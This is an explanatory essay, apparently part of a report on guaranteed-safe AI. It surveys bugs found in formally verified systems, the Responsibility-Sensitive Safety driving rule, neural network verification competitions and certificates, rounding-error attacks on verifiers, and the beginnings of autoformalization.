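A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and used tools that duplicated messages, reordered them and produced operating-system errors.

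They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim, for instance, deleted its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash before the write finished destroyed both. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The software did this anyway, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable the feature. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug because they understood the required property differently. The other bug was in a Chapar test program, which contained a check that could never fail.

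The last three were in verification tools. When the underlying prover crashed, one of IronFleet's tools misread the output and reported that the program had passed, even if it asserted something false. Isabelle can export proof certificates, which guard against some faults of this kind.

Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, wrote the C compiler CompCert and used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the machine-level code it produces behaves as the original C program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers, including CompCert, and compared the results, since a difference means that at least one compiler is wrong. The method exposed more than 325 bugs across the compilers. In CompCert, it exposed six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that Leroy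 had not verified. Two more arose because the model of the PowerPC processor lacked a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next program in the chain caught those errors.

The faults that the two studies located add up as follows:

| Location of the fault | Distributed systems | CompCert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specifications | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Models of hardware | not studied | 2 | 2 |
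| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code, interfaces and resource limits | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The table omits a handful of CompCert crashes whose location Yang and colleagues do not give. One of the 17 faults in the last category is borderline. A function that Verdi's developers had verified ran out of memory when another server had fallen far behind. Its proof was valid but did not cover memory use.

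The lack of errors in the proved parts is impressive. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in its "middle end", the part that transforms and optimises code, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems included 12 protocol bugs, but those systems were larger and far more widely used, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

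Hardware faults are probably undercounted. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the hardware, the operating system and the core of the verifiers from their study, and random C programs are a poor way to find processor faults. seL4's developers still can't rule out errors in cache handling.

Verifying more of the code is a straightforward remedy for most of the 24 faults. Leroy extended CompCert's verified portion partly in response to the bug reports, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. Wrong specifications and wrong models of the world are harder to deal with, because a proof takes them as given. They account for only four of the faults, but these programs needed only modest models of their surroundings. A guaranteed-safe AI system would need a much larger model, so this share would probably rise.

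### Ratings at the start, and the outcome

seL4 was well posed because a kernel is a closed digital system. Its inputs arrive in fixed formats, its state is a finite amount of memory, and everything the specification mentions happens inside the computer. The team could therefore write down the correct response to every possible input. This was still laborious. Fisher and colleagues note that correctness is easy to state for a compiler but not for a microkernel, and they suggest this as one reason why seL4 took 13 person-years and CompCert three. Another is that a compiler divides neatly into separate stages.

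The ratings below are judgements as of each project's start.

| Predictor | seL4 | HACMS |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | High: anyone could run a proof checker to see whether the code refines the specification | Medium: properties such as memory safety had formal meanings, but "more secure" left open which ones to prove |
| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: the earlier completed proof covered an idealised kernel of 320 lines | Medium: a verified kernel and compiler existed, but no verified vehicle |
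| Feedback speed | Medium: Isabelle checked each step at once, but the proof could take months to reach a design flaw | Low: the red team attacked the new software only at the end of each phase, about 18 months apart |
| Testable milestones | Low: the team's account mentions none announced in advance | High: each phase ended with working vehicles and an outside attack |
| Funding | Medium: NICTA had government funding, but the team gives no early estimate of the full cost | Medium: DARPA planned four and a half years of work, but its managers give no budget |
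| Leadership | Medium: Klein's team could redesign the kernel to suit the proof, but nobody had delivered a comparable one | Medium: DARPA's managers could direct the work, but nobody had delivered a comparable vehicle |

A published budget covering the whole plan would have raised both programs' funding ratings to high. Red-team attacks every six months would have raised HACMS's rating for feedback speed to medium, and dated, testable targets would have raised seL4's rating for milestones.

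The medium rating for maturity fits seL4, since nearly half of the proof effort went into tools that the team had to build or improve first. The two low ratings did not lead to failure. The HACMS researchers got quick feedback from their proof tools and test flights, but feedback on whether they had chosen the right properties to prove was slow. The red team never found that they had chosen badly, but if it had, they might have lost most of a phase.

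HACMS built on seL4 and CompCert, so its success is not independent of seL4's. Researchers at UCLA had attempted the same kind of proof as seL4's in the late 1970s, when they tried to verify a secure version of the Unix kernel by proving functional correctness through refinement. Klein and colleagues report that after five person-years the UCLA team had finished 90 per cent of the specification but only 20 per cent of the proofs, and that its simplifications made the kernel ten times slower. The goal was about as well posed as seL4's, but machine support for proofs was rudimentary and even basic programming language features were hard to reason about. By the criteria used here, the UCLA project would have rated high on well-posedness and low on maturity.

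## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formal safety rule for self-driving cars

A car on a public road has no barrier between itself and other people, unlike the seL4 kernel, which programs can reach only through a few entry points. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical rule for driving among other people, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought that year.

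RSS has the three parts of a guaranteed-safe design. The world model consists of equations of motion and limits on what other road users will do. The specification is that the car is never responsible for a crash, with responsibility defined mathematically. The verifier is a proof on paper that a car obeying the rule meets the specification.

The authors wanted a proof because they considered road testing impractical. By their estimate, human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this with test drives would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the company would have to repeat the drives after every change to its planning software.

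### A safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car needs enough room to stop behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive this minimum distance:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- v and u are the current speeds of the rear car and the front car.
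- ρ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the strongest braking that the front car will apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time if it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

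Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and another 124.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the minimum distance is about 83 metres. If B is 10, the front car stops in 45 metres and the minimum distance rises to about 94 metres.

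The proof relies on b being smaller than B. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it from closing at the end.

An induction like the one for the water tank extends this to a whole journey. The situation is "dangerous" when the gap is below the minimum. Once it becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The rear car enters each dangerous period with just enough room, so it leaves each one without hitting the car in front. It cannot crash at other times, because the gap has to become dangerous before it can close.

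The proof holds whether B is 8 or 10 m/s². But a car that keeps a distance of 83 metres because its designers chose 8 may crash if the front car brakes at 10. If the rear car brakes no harder than 4, it hits the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. Braking at 10 is realistic, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use that value for a car in another example. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and they want regulators to set the values.

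Koopman, Osyk and Weast note in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that most vehicles are not built to brake harder than about 9.8 metres per second squared. Some probably can brake harder, for instance because their owners have fitted better brakes or tyres. Weast worked at Intel, and the paper came out of a joint project to check and improve RSS.

The same project found crashes that the formula misses. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 follows a truck that can brake only at 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the corrected formula of Koopman and colleagues gives about 2.4 metres, because the car is still accelerating when the truck starts to brake. The original proof is still correct, because it excludes cases like this one, where b is larger than B. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that restriction only inside the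 proof, so an engineer who copied the formula could easily overlook it.

The existing correctness proofs were still pen-and-paper proofs when Hasuo reviewed the field in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then formalised the rule for following another car and proved it safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with control decisions. It also compiled the model into Python code and used monitors to measure how well the model agreed with simulated cars.

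### From "no crash" to "never the cause of a crash"

No self-driving car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash. If it is surrounded by vehicles on a motorway and one swerves into it, it has no escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They based their rules on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. There are five rules. A driver should not hit a car from behind or cut in recklessly, should give right of way rather than take it, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

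Responsibility-Sensitive Safety then defines these rules mathematically. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are closer than the minimum distances both lengthwise and sideways, because they can't collide otherwise. If the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, the cars must stop moving sideways towards each other. If the lengthwise distance was the last, the rear car must brake. A road user is responsible for a crash if it didn't respond as required.

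This makes the specification provable, because it depends on the car's own conduct. It also keeps the calculation small, since the car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. If every road user complied, there would provably be no collisions. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts the weaker goal for the same reason, and describes the achievable guarantee as not causing a collision within the next one or two seconds.

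The drawback is that people can be hurt in crashes the specification permits. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when a car is too close to stop, the car may hit the pedestrian without being responsible. In some crashes, neither party is responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it, which kept a proper distance, hits the stationary vehicle. The following car was entitled to assume that the car ahead would respond properly to any obstacle. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash.

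The fifth rule recovers some of the lost safety by requiring the car to try to evade a crash that someone else is about to cause. It assumes that the other vehicle will continue its current behaviour, so it can't guarantee that the car will avoid the crash.

Researchers have found the definition of responsibility useful for testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow RSS, but uses the rules in simulation to decide who is responsible for a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) relies mainly on a different model, tied to the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. That model brakes gradually, which the researchers consider closer to how drivers behave than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe". They also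 apply RSS to check whether the verdict on responsibility depends on the model. The need for this check suggests that "cause" has several defensible formal meanings.

### Other road users as limits on motion

RSS contains no theory of what drivers and pedestrians think or want. It handles this Knightian uncertainty by assuming limits on how people can move, and its guarantee covers every behaviour within those limits. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second, with acceleration and braking of at most 2 metres per second squared. The pedestrian can then move half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian.

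The designers have to assume limits on what might be hidden where the car cannot see. A car can pull out from beside a building, for example, only if they assume a maximum speed for traffic behind the building. Without that assumption it could never pull out, because there might always be a faster car further away.

These limits exclude things people can physically do. IEEE, the engineering association that later standardised such assumptions, asks in its *Overview of P2846* (2022) whether a driver should expect a pedestrian to jump into the road without warning, or only what is "reasonably foreseeable". Choosing a limit is therefore partly a decision about which risks society will accept, so measurements of pedestrians can't settle it alone.

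The car's own braking ability is uncertain too. Koopman and colleagues list worn or wet brakes, cold tyres, slopes and bends, which can all lengthen the stopping distance. Conditions may also change while the car is braking. These calculations from the formula show that the effect on the following distance is large. Both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the other values are from the first example.

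| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| First example | 83 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 | 94 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 139 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2, for instance on ice | 207 m |
| The rear car will brake at 7 or harder | 30 m |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of at most 2 | 70 m |

The last row uses example values that Hasuo takes from Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated RSS against recordings of everyday driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites further studies of RSS in recorded car-following and in motorway traffic. Calibration can find values that suit normal driving, but the guarantee depends on how often somebody exceeds them, and such events are rare.

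Even 70 metres is a long gap at this speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers often leave much less than 45 metres. A car that leaves twice as much room as everyone else slows traffic and encourages other drivers to cut in, but a car that leaves 30 metres needs brakes that are certain to work. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) presents a version of the rule for driver assistance that is supposed to eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow, but the formal guarantee holds only if everyone complies.

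Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as an icy hill or a flat dry road, and proving safety separately in each. The car could then drive less cautiously where conditions are good. The only probabilistic step is judging which category the car is in, and the guarantee doesn't hold if that judgement is wrong.

### Perception errors and missing rules

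To apply the rule for safe following distance, the car must know the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. It gets these from sensors and, increasingly, neural networks, which pose their own verification problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish a "miss", when the system mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a "ghost", when it brakes for a danger that doesn't exist. They want at most one such error per billion hours.

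The proposed solution is to build three independent sensing systems, for example from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and take the majority result. If each system makes each type of error with probability at most p per hour, the combined system's probability of error is at most 6cp² per hour, where c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would by chance. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, that is at most 0.6 errors per billion hours. The company can then test each system on about 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

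The calculation is correct but depends heavily on c. If c is 100, the bound rises to 60 errors per billion hours. The authors argue that c should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons, such as bad weather for cameras and stray metal objects for radar. That is plausible, but 100,000 hours of recordings cannot confirm it, because if c is 1, two given systems fail together only about once in ten billion hours. Checking the sensors' independence therefore requires the billion hours of testing that the authors hoped to avoid.

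Hasuo also notes that each RSS rule covers only one type of situation, such as following, cutting in or crossing, while real roads present an enormous number of situations. He recommends letting a complex controller drive as long as the RSS conditions hold, and having a simple one take over with the proven response when the car is about to violate them. This resembles the verified geofence on the HACMS helicopter. Each rule stays valid once proven, so researchers can keep adding more. In situations that no rule covers, the car relies on the complex controller alone. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the original rules are written as equations of motion and not in formal logic, so researchers cannot derive their logical consequences.

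### Standards and present use

RSS influenced industry standards but did not become one. IEEE (2021) reported that its working group had reviewed RSS together with competing models. According to IEEE (2022), Weast chaired the group for more than two years before Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a Mobileye competitor, became acting chair. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, was published in 2022. Its binding part specifies which assumptions developers must consider about other road users, including their braking and response times.

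Mobileye had hoped that regulators would set the numbers. Instead, IEEE (2024) published a guide to choosing and validating them, then amended the standard in 2025. IEEE warns that following the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

Mobileye still uses RSS as one of two safety frameworks for its driverless taxis, alongside an independent layer that checks every driving decision, according to its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale*. Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz also has an "RSS-based driving policy", according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports that about 100 of these vehicles were in testing and that driverless operation in the United States was planned for the second half of 2026. Mobileye also intends to start its own American service with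 about 100 taxis in 2027 and expand to roughly 17,000 over five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026). Researchers continue to extend the rule, for instance to driving software that runs outside the car in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

### Ratings at the start, and the outcome

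The goal rated here is a working self-driving car that provably never causes a crash. The ratings are judgements as of 2017.

| Predictor | Rating and reason | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Medium: responsibility had a formal definition, but the authors left the parameter values to regulators | Agreed values for each type of road and weather would have made it high |
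| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: proofs existed for simplified physical systems, but not for a whole car in traffic | A verified car in public use would have made it high |
| Feedback speed | Low: only years of driving could reveal whether the assumptions and sensors were good enough | A way to measure rare violations within a year would have made it medium |
| Testable milestones | Low: the paper set targets for sensing errors, but no dates and no tests open to outsiders | Dated public tests would have made it high |
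| Funding | Medium: Mobileye had a wealthy new owner, but the paper gave no estimate of the cost | A published budget covering the whole plan would have made it high |
| Leadership | Medium: Shashua could direct the work at Mobileye, but nobody had delivered a comparable car | A previous success with a verified vehicle would have made it high |

These ratings match seL4's except on well-posedness and feedback speed, where RSS is one level lower. The outcomes are consistent with that difference. Both teams produced a sound proof, but seL4's covers the code of a working kernel, while the RSS proof covers a driving rule whose numbers and sensor readings must come from other sources. Two cases are too few to show that poorer well-posedness and slower feedback explain the outcomes, and a road is a harder setting than a computer in other ways.

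Mobileye's deployment also took longer than planned. JNS's *Israeli-developed robotaxis to debut in Munich next year*, which appears to date from 2021, announced driverless taxis for the following year, but the later Volkswagen vehicles were still in testing there. This is weak evidence about RSS, because sensors, regulation and business decisions can also delay a taxi service. The test fleet also can't show that the cars meet the target of one error per billion hours, since a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than a thousand years to drive that long.

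## Proofs about neural networks

Self-driving cars and most other modern AI systems rely on neural networks, which are large formulas whose numbers, called parameters, a computer has adjusted to fit examples. A trained network has no readable design, so researchers can't check it against one as the seL4 team checked code against a specification. Instead, they prove that for every input in some region X, the output lies in a permitted set Y. For a network that advises pilots, X might contain every encounter with an aircraft close ahead, and Y all advice except "carry on". For a network that labels photographs, X is usually a photograph and every version of it in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount ε, and Y contains only the right label. This second property is called local robustness.

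Like other guarantees that only relate inputs to outputs, these proofs need no world model, but they can't show that aircraft following the network's advice won't collide.

### A network with two units

A typical network consists of units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network sets the flow into a water tank. Its input x is the space left in the tank, between 0 and 2, and its output is the flow y:

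p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 1), y = p − q

This network sets the flow equal to the space left, up to a maximum of 1. An engineer who had not noticed this might want a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit in turn. Here p lies between 0 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because it combines p = 2, which requires x = 2, with q = 0, which requires x ≤ 1.

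Branch and bound splits the input region into pieces to get tighter bounds. If x is between 0 and 1, y is at most 1. If x is between 1 and 1.5, p is at most 1.5 and q is at least 0, so y is at most 1.5. If x is between 1.5 and 2, p is at most 2 and q is at least 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. The property holds in all three pieces, so it holds for the whole region.

A verifier can also carry formulas instead of plain numbers from layer to layer. Since p equals x and q is at least x − 1, y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the property without splitting. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval bounds as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. More elaborate methods that adjust such formulas are slower but give tighter bounds.

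The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. For example, suppose two units have values a and b, each in an interval of width w. The next layer computes a + b and a − b, and the layer after that computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives a and b again. (Large constants can keep every value positive, so that ReLU changes nothing.) The true width is still w, but the interval method gives a + b and a − b a width of 2w each, and half their sum also gets a width of 2w. Repeating these layers doubles the estimate every two layers, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times the true width. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, in which the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers even though the true range does not grow.

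Negative weights make interval bounds loose. As *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes, the bounds are exact when a network has no negative weights, but that restriction severely limits what the network can learn.

### From aircraft advice to an annual competition

The best-known early result concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to verify these networks, each of which had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

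Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of these each unit does, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex puts off these choices for as long as possible. Often, fixing about a tenth of the units determined the rest.

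The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens, for a total of 171 problems. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. One proved property was that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. One counterexample exposed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The other 35 violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The team later decided that this rule was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are built to favour repeating their previous advice.

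Researchers have held an annual competition for verification tools since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. These are its results on some of the sets:

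| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
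| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Proofs about the aircraft networks have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per proof of its first property. In 2026, three tools solved every aircraft problem within the time limit, and the winner often took about two seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the gain.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers, one of whom had written another verifier before, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This suggests that AI can already speed up work on verifiers, at least for experts.

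The overall figure of 94 per cent makes performance look better than it is, because the participants vote on which sets enter the main track and almost a third of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set chosen partly for its difficulty. The networks in that set also show the trade-off between provability and accuracy. Their developers had trained them to be easy to verify, yet one that labelled 84 per cent of its test photographs correctly was provably robust on only 66 per cent, for pixel changes of at most 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labelled 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent.

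Nobody checks the competition's proofs either. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a claim refuted by a counterexample loses 150. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, earned full marks on two sets, although its developer calls its positive results unsound. ACT, which finished tenth, claimed that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, while the winner could prove only 123 of them. ACT may be right about the rest, but the absence of a counterexample doesn't establish that. Ladner and colleagues aim to eventually require proofs that others can check, which would make these results proof certificates.

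### The distance to frontier models

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The networks in the competition's vision-transformer set have at most 76,000 parameters, because the researchers who proposed them kept them shallow and narrow. A set of image generators also includes some transformers, but none of its networks has more than 68 million parameters.

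However, size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, while no tool proved anything about traffic-sign networks a hundredth of its size. Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which makes the input region very small. Difficulty also depends on the type of unit and the training method.

It is also unclear what to prove about a language model, as the sentence classifiers show. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence in various ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't cover new rewordings whose lists fall outside the box, or anything a chatbot might say in reply. A verifier that could handle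 a trillion parameters would still need a better specification.

But guaranteed-safe AI doesn't necessarily require proofs about the largest networks. Designers can check a system's outputs instead, or train a smaller controller that is easier to verify, as ARIA plans to do.

### Neural certificates

Given a world model, certificate functions extend these proofs from a network's outputs to the effects of those outputs in the world. Suppose a machine in state s moves to state f(s) at each step, where f combines the world model with the controller's decisions. A certificate is a function V that is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the machine reaches its target. If V starts at 12 and falls by at least 0.5 at each step, the machine must reach its target within 24 steps.

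A barrier certificate proves safety in a similar way. It is a function that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and it never rises along a trajectory, so the machine can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. It works like the invariant that shows the water tank won't overflow. If the system is partly random, a related function that falls on average can bound the probability of success, as in Žikelić (2023), *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*.

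In a neural certificate, V is a second neural network. Training produces a candidate, but *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that approximation errors leave it without any guarantee. A checker must confirm that V meets the conditions in every state. One way is to combine V, the controller and the world model into a single network that computes V(f(s)) − V(s), and have a verifier prove that this is always negative outside the target. As with any proof certificate, the process that finds V needn't be trustworthy.

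The verified examples are small. One set in the 2026 competition covers control tasks whose states have two to six numbers. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, half of them by finding counterexamples. In another set, α,β-CROWN proved 68 stability properties of a simulated quadcopter with a six-number state and refuted 12. A small network approximated the quadcopter's physics, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not to a real aircraft.

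Larger states are difficult to check because the number of cases can grow exponentially. A checker that tests ten values of each number in the state needs a million points for six numbers and 10²⁰ for twenty. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds that most methods rely on logical solvers that handle deep networks poorly, and that most assume full knowledge of the system. The second problem is harder to overcome in the open world.

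Researchers are trying several approaches to the problem of scale. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into training, so that a training error of zero is the proof, and reports that the method scales well with the size of the state. Others settle for a probabilistic guarantee over a limited period, based on sampled trajectories.

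Certificates have done particularly well on computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) trained them on random runs of hardware designs and confirmed them with a logical solver. The method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on a standard set of designs. Chip designs are a favourable case because they completely describe the system's behaviour, so building the world model takes almost no extra work.

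### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers after each calculation, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They took networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs and darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it as robust. Within the certified region, they found the image that came closest to fooling the network, then made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

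In a second attack, they designed the network themselves and fooled CROWN, a method the 2026 winner builds on. This matters if a regulator has to verify a network from a developer it doesn't trust.

Such borderline cases are probably rare in ordinary use, but a guarantee should also hold against someone who looks for them. Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc patches can't solve the problem. Verifiers must account for rounding in both the network and their own calculations, or developers must use networks with simpler arithmetic that avoids rounding. The fault resembles the two CompCert bugs that came from an incomplete model of the processor. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms still implicitly assume exact arithmetic. The French tool PyRAT, however, is designed to handle rounding soundly on ordinary processors.

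### Public funding

Governments have paid for much of this research. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge grants from the US Air Force, DARPA, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the German Research Foundation. Two companies covered the competition's computing costs.

Several American programs have sought guarantees for learned systems. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to provide continuing assurance for vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its AI Quantified program, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. The NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with about $20 million, partly from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The competition's results are hard to credit to any one program because the tools come from about a dozen universities with many sponsors.

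### Ratings at the start, and the outcome

The goal rated here is to build a tool that can prove or refute safety properties of the neural networks engineers want to use in safety-critical machines. The ratings are judgements as of early 2017, when Katz and colleagues published Reluplex.

| Predictor | Rating and reason | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Medium: each property had an exact meaning, but nobody had settled which properties make a network safe | A regulator's list of required properties would have made it high |
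| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: proofs existed for networks with 10 to 20 hidden units | A verified network in real use would have made it high |
| Feedback speed | High: a solver usually proved or refuted a property within days | Properties that only years of flying could test would have made it low |
| Testable milestones | Low: the team listed future work without dates or tests | Target networks with deadlines would have made it high |
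| Funding | Low: the team acknowledged only a grant from Intel, of unstated size | A commitment of several years, such as DARPA's later that year, would have made it medium |
| Leadership | Medium: the researchers controlled their own tool but had not delivered a comparable one | A previous success on this scale would have made it high |

The outcome fits the high rating for feedback speed. Within nine years, tools went from handling 300 units to handling a network with 138 million parameters, and teams could test each new idea on shared problems. The weaknesses in milestones and funding that earned low ratings did little visible harm, partly because public money and the competition arrived soon afterwards. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition provides dates and outside tests but no targets, so its results don't show how far the field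 is from a network that an aviation regulator would certify.

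## Autoformalization: AI systems that write formal statements and proofs

Autoformalization, one of the seven agendas in the guaranteed-safe AI family, could spare experts the years of manual work that went into proofs like seL4's. AI systems now write such proofs well, sooner than many researchers expected. They are less reliable at stating what needs proving, and a proof checker cannot detect when they state the wrong thing to prove.

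### Szegedy's proposal

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, set out the agenda for autoformalization in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that machines could learn general reasoning by reading mathematics and translating it into formal language. Only a tiny part of mathematics exists in formal languages, so without automatic translation, provers have little training data and people have to formalise each new subject by hand.

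Szegedy's draft of July 2019 starts from a simple version of the system, with a translator and a prover. The translator turns an informal statement into several formal candidates, and the prover tries to prove or refute each one. If a candidate is true, but not trivially true, it is probably a correct translation. The matched pair of statements then helps train the translator, and the proof helps train the prover. As the translator improves, it gives the prover more statements to practise on, which can help the prover confirm more translations.

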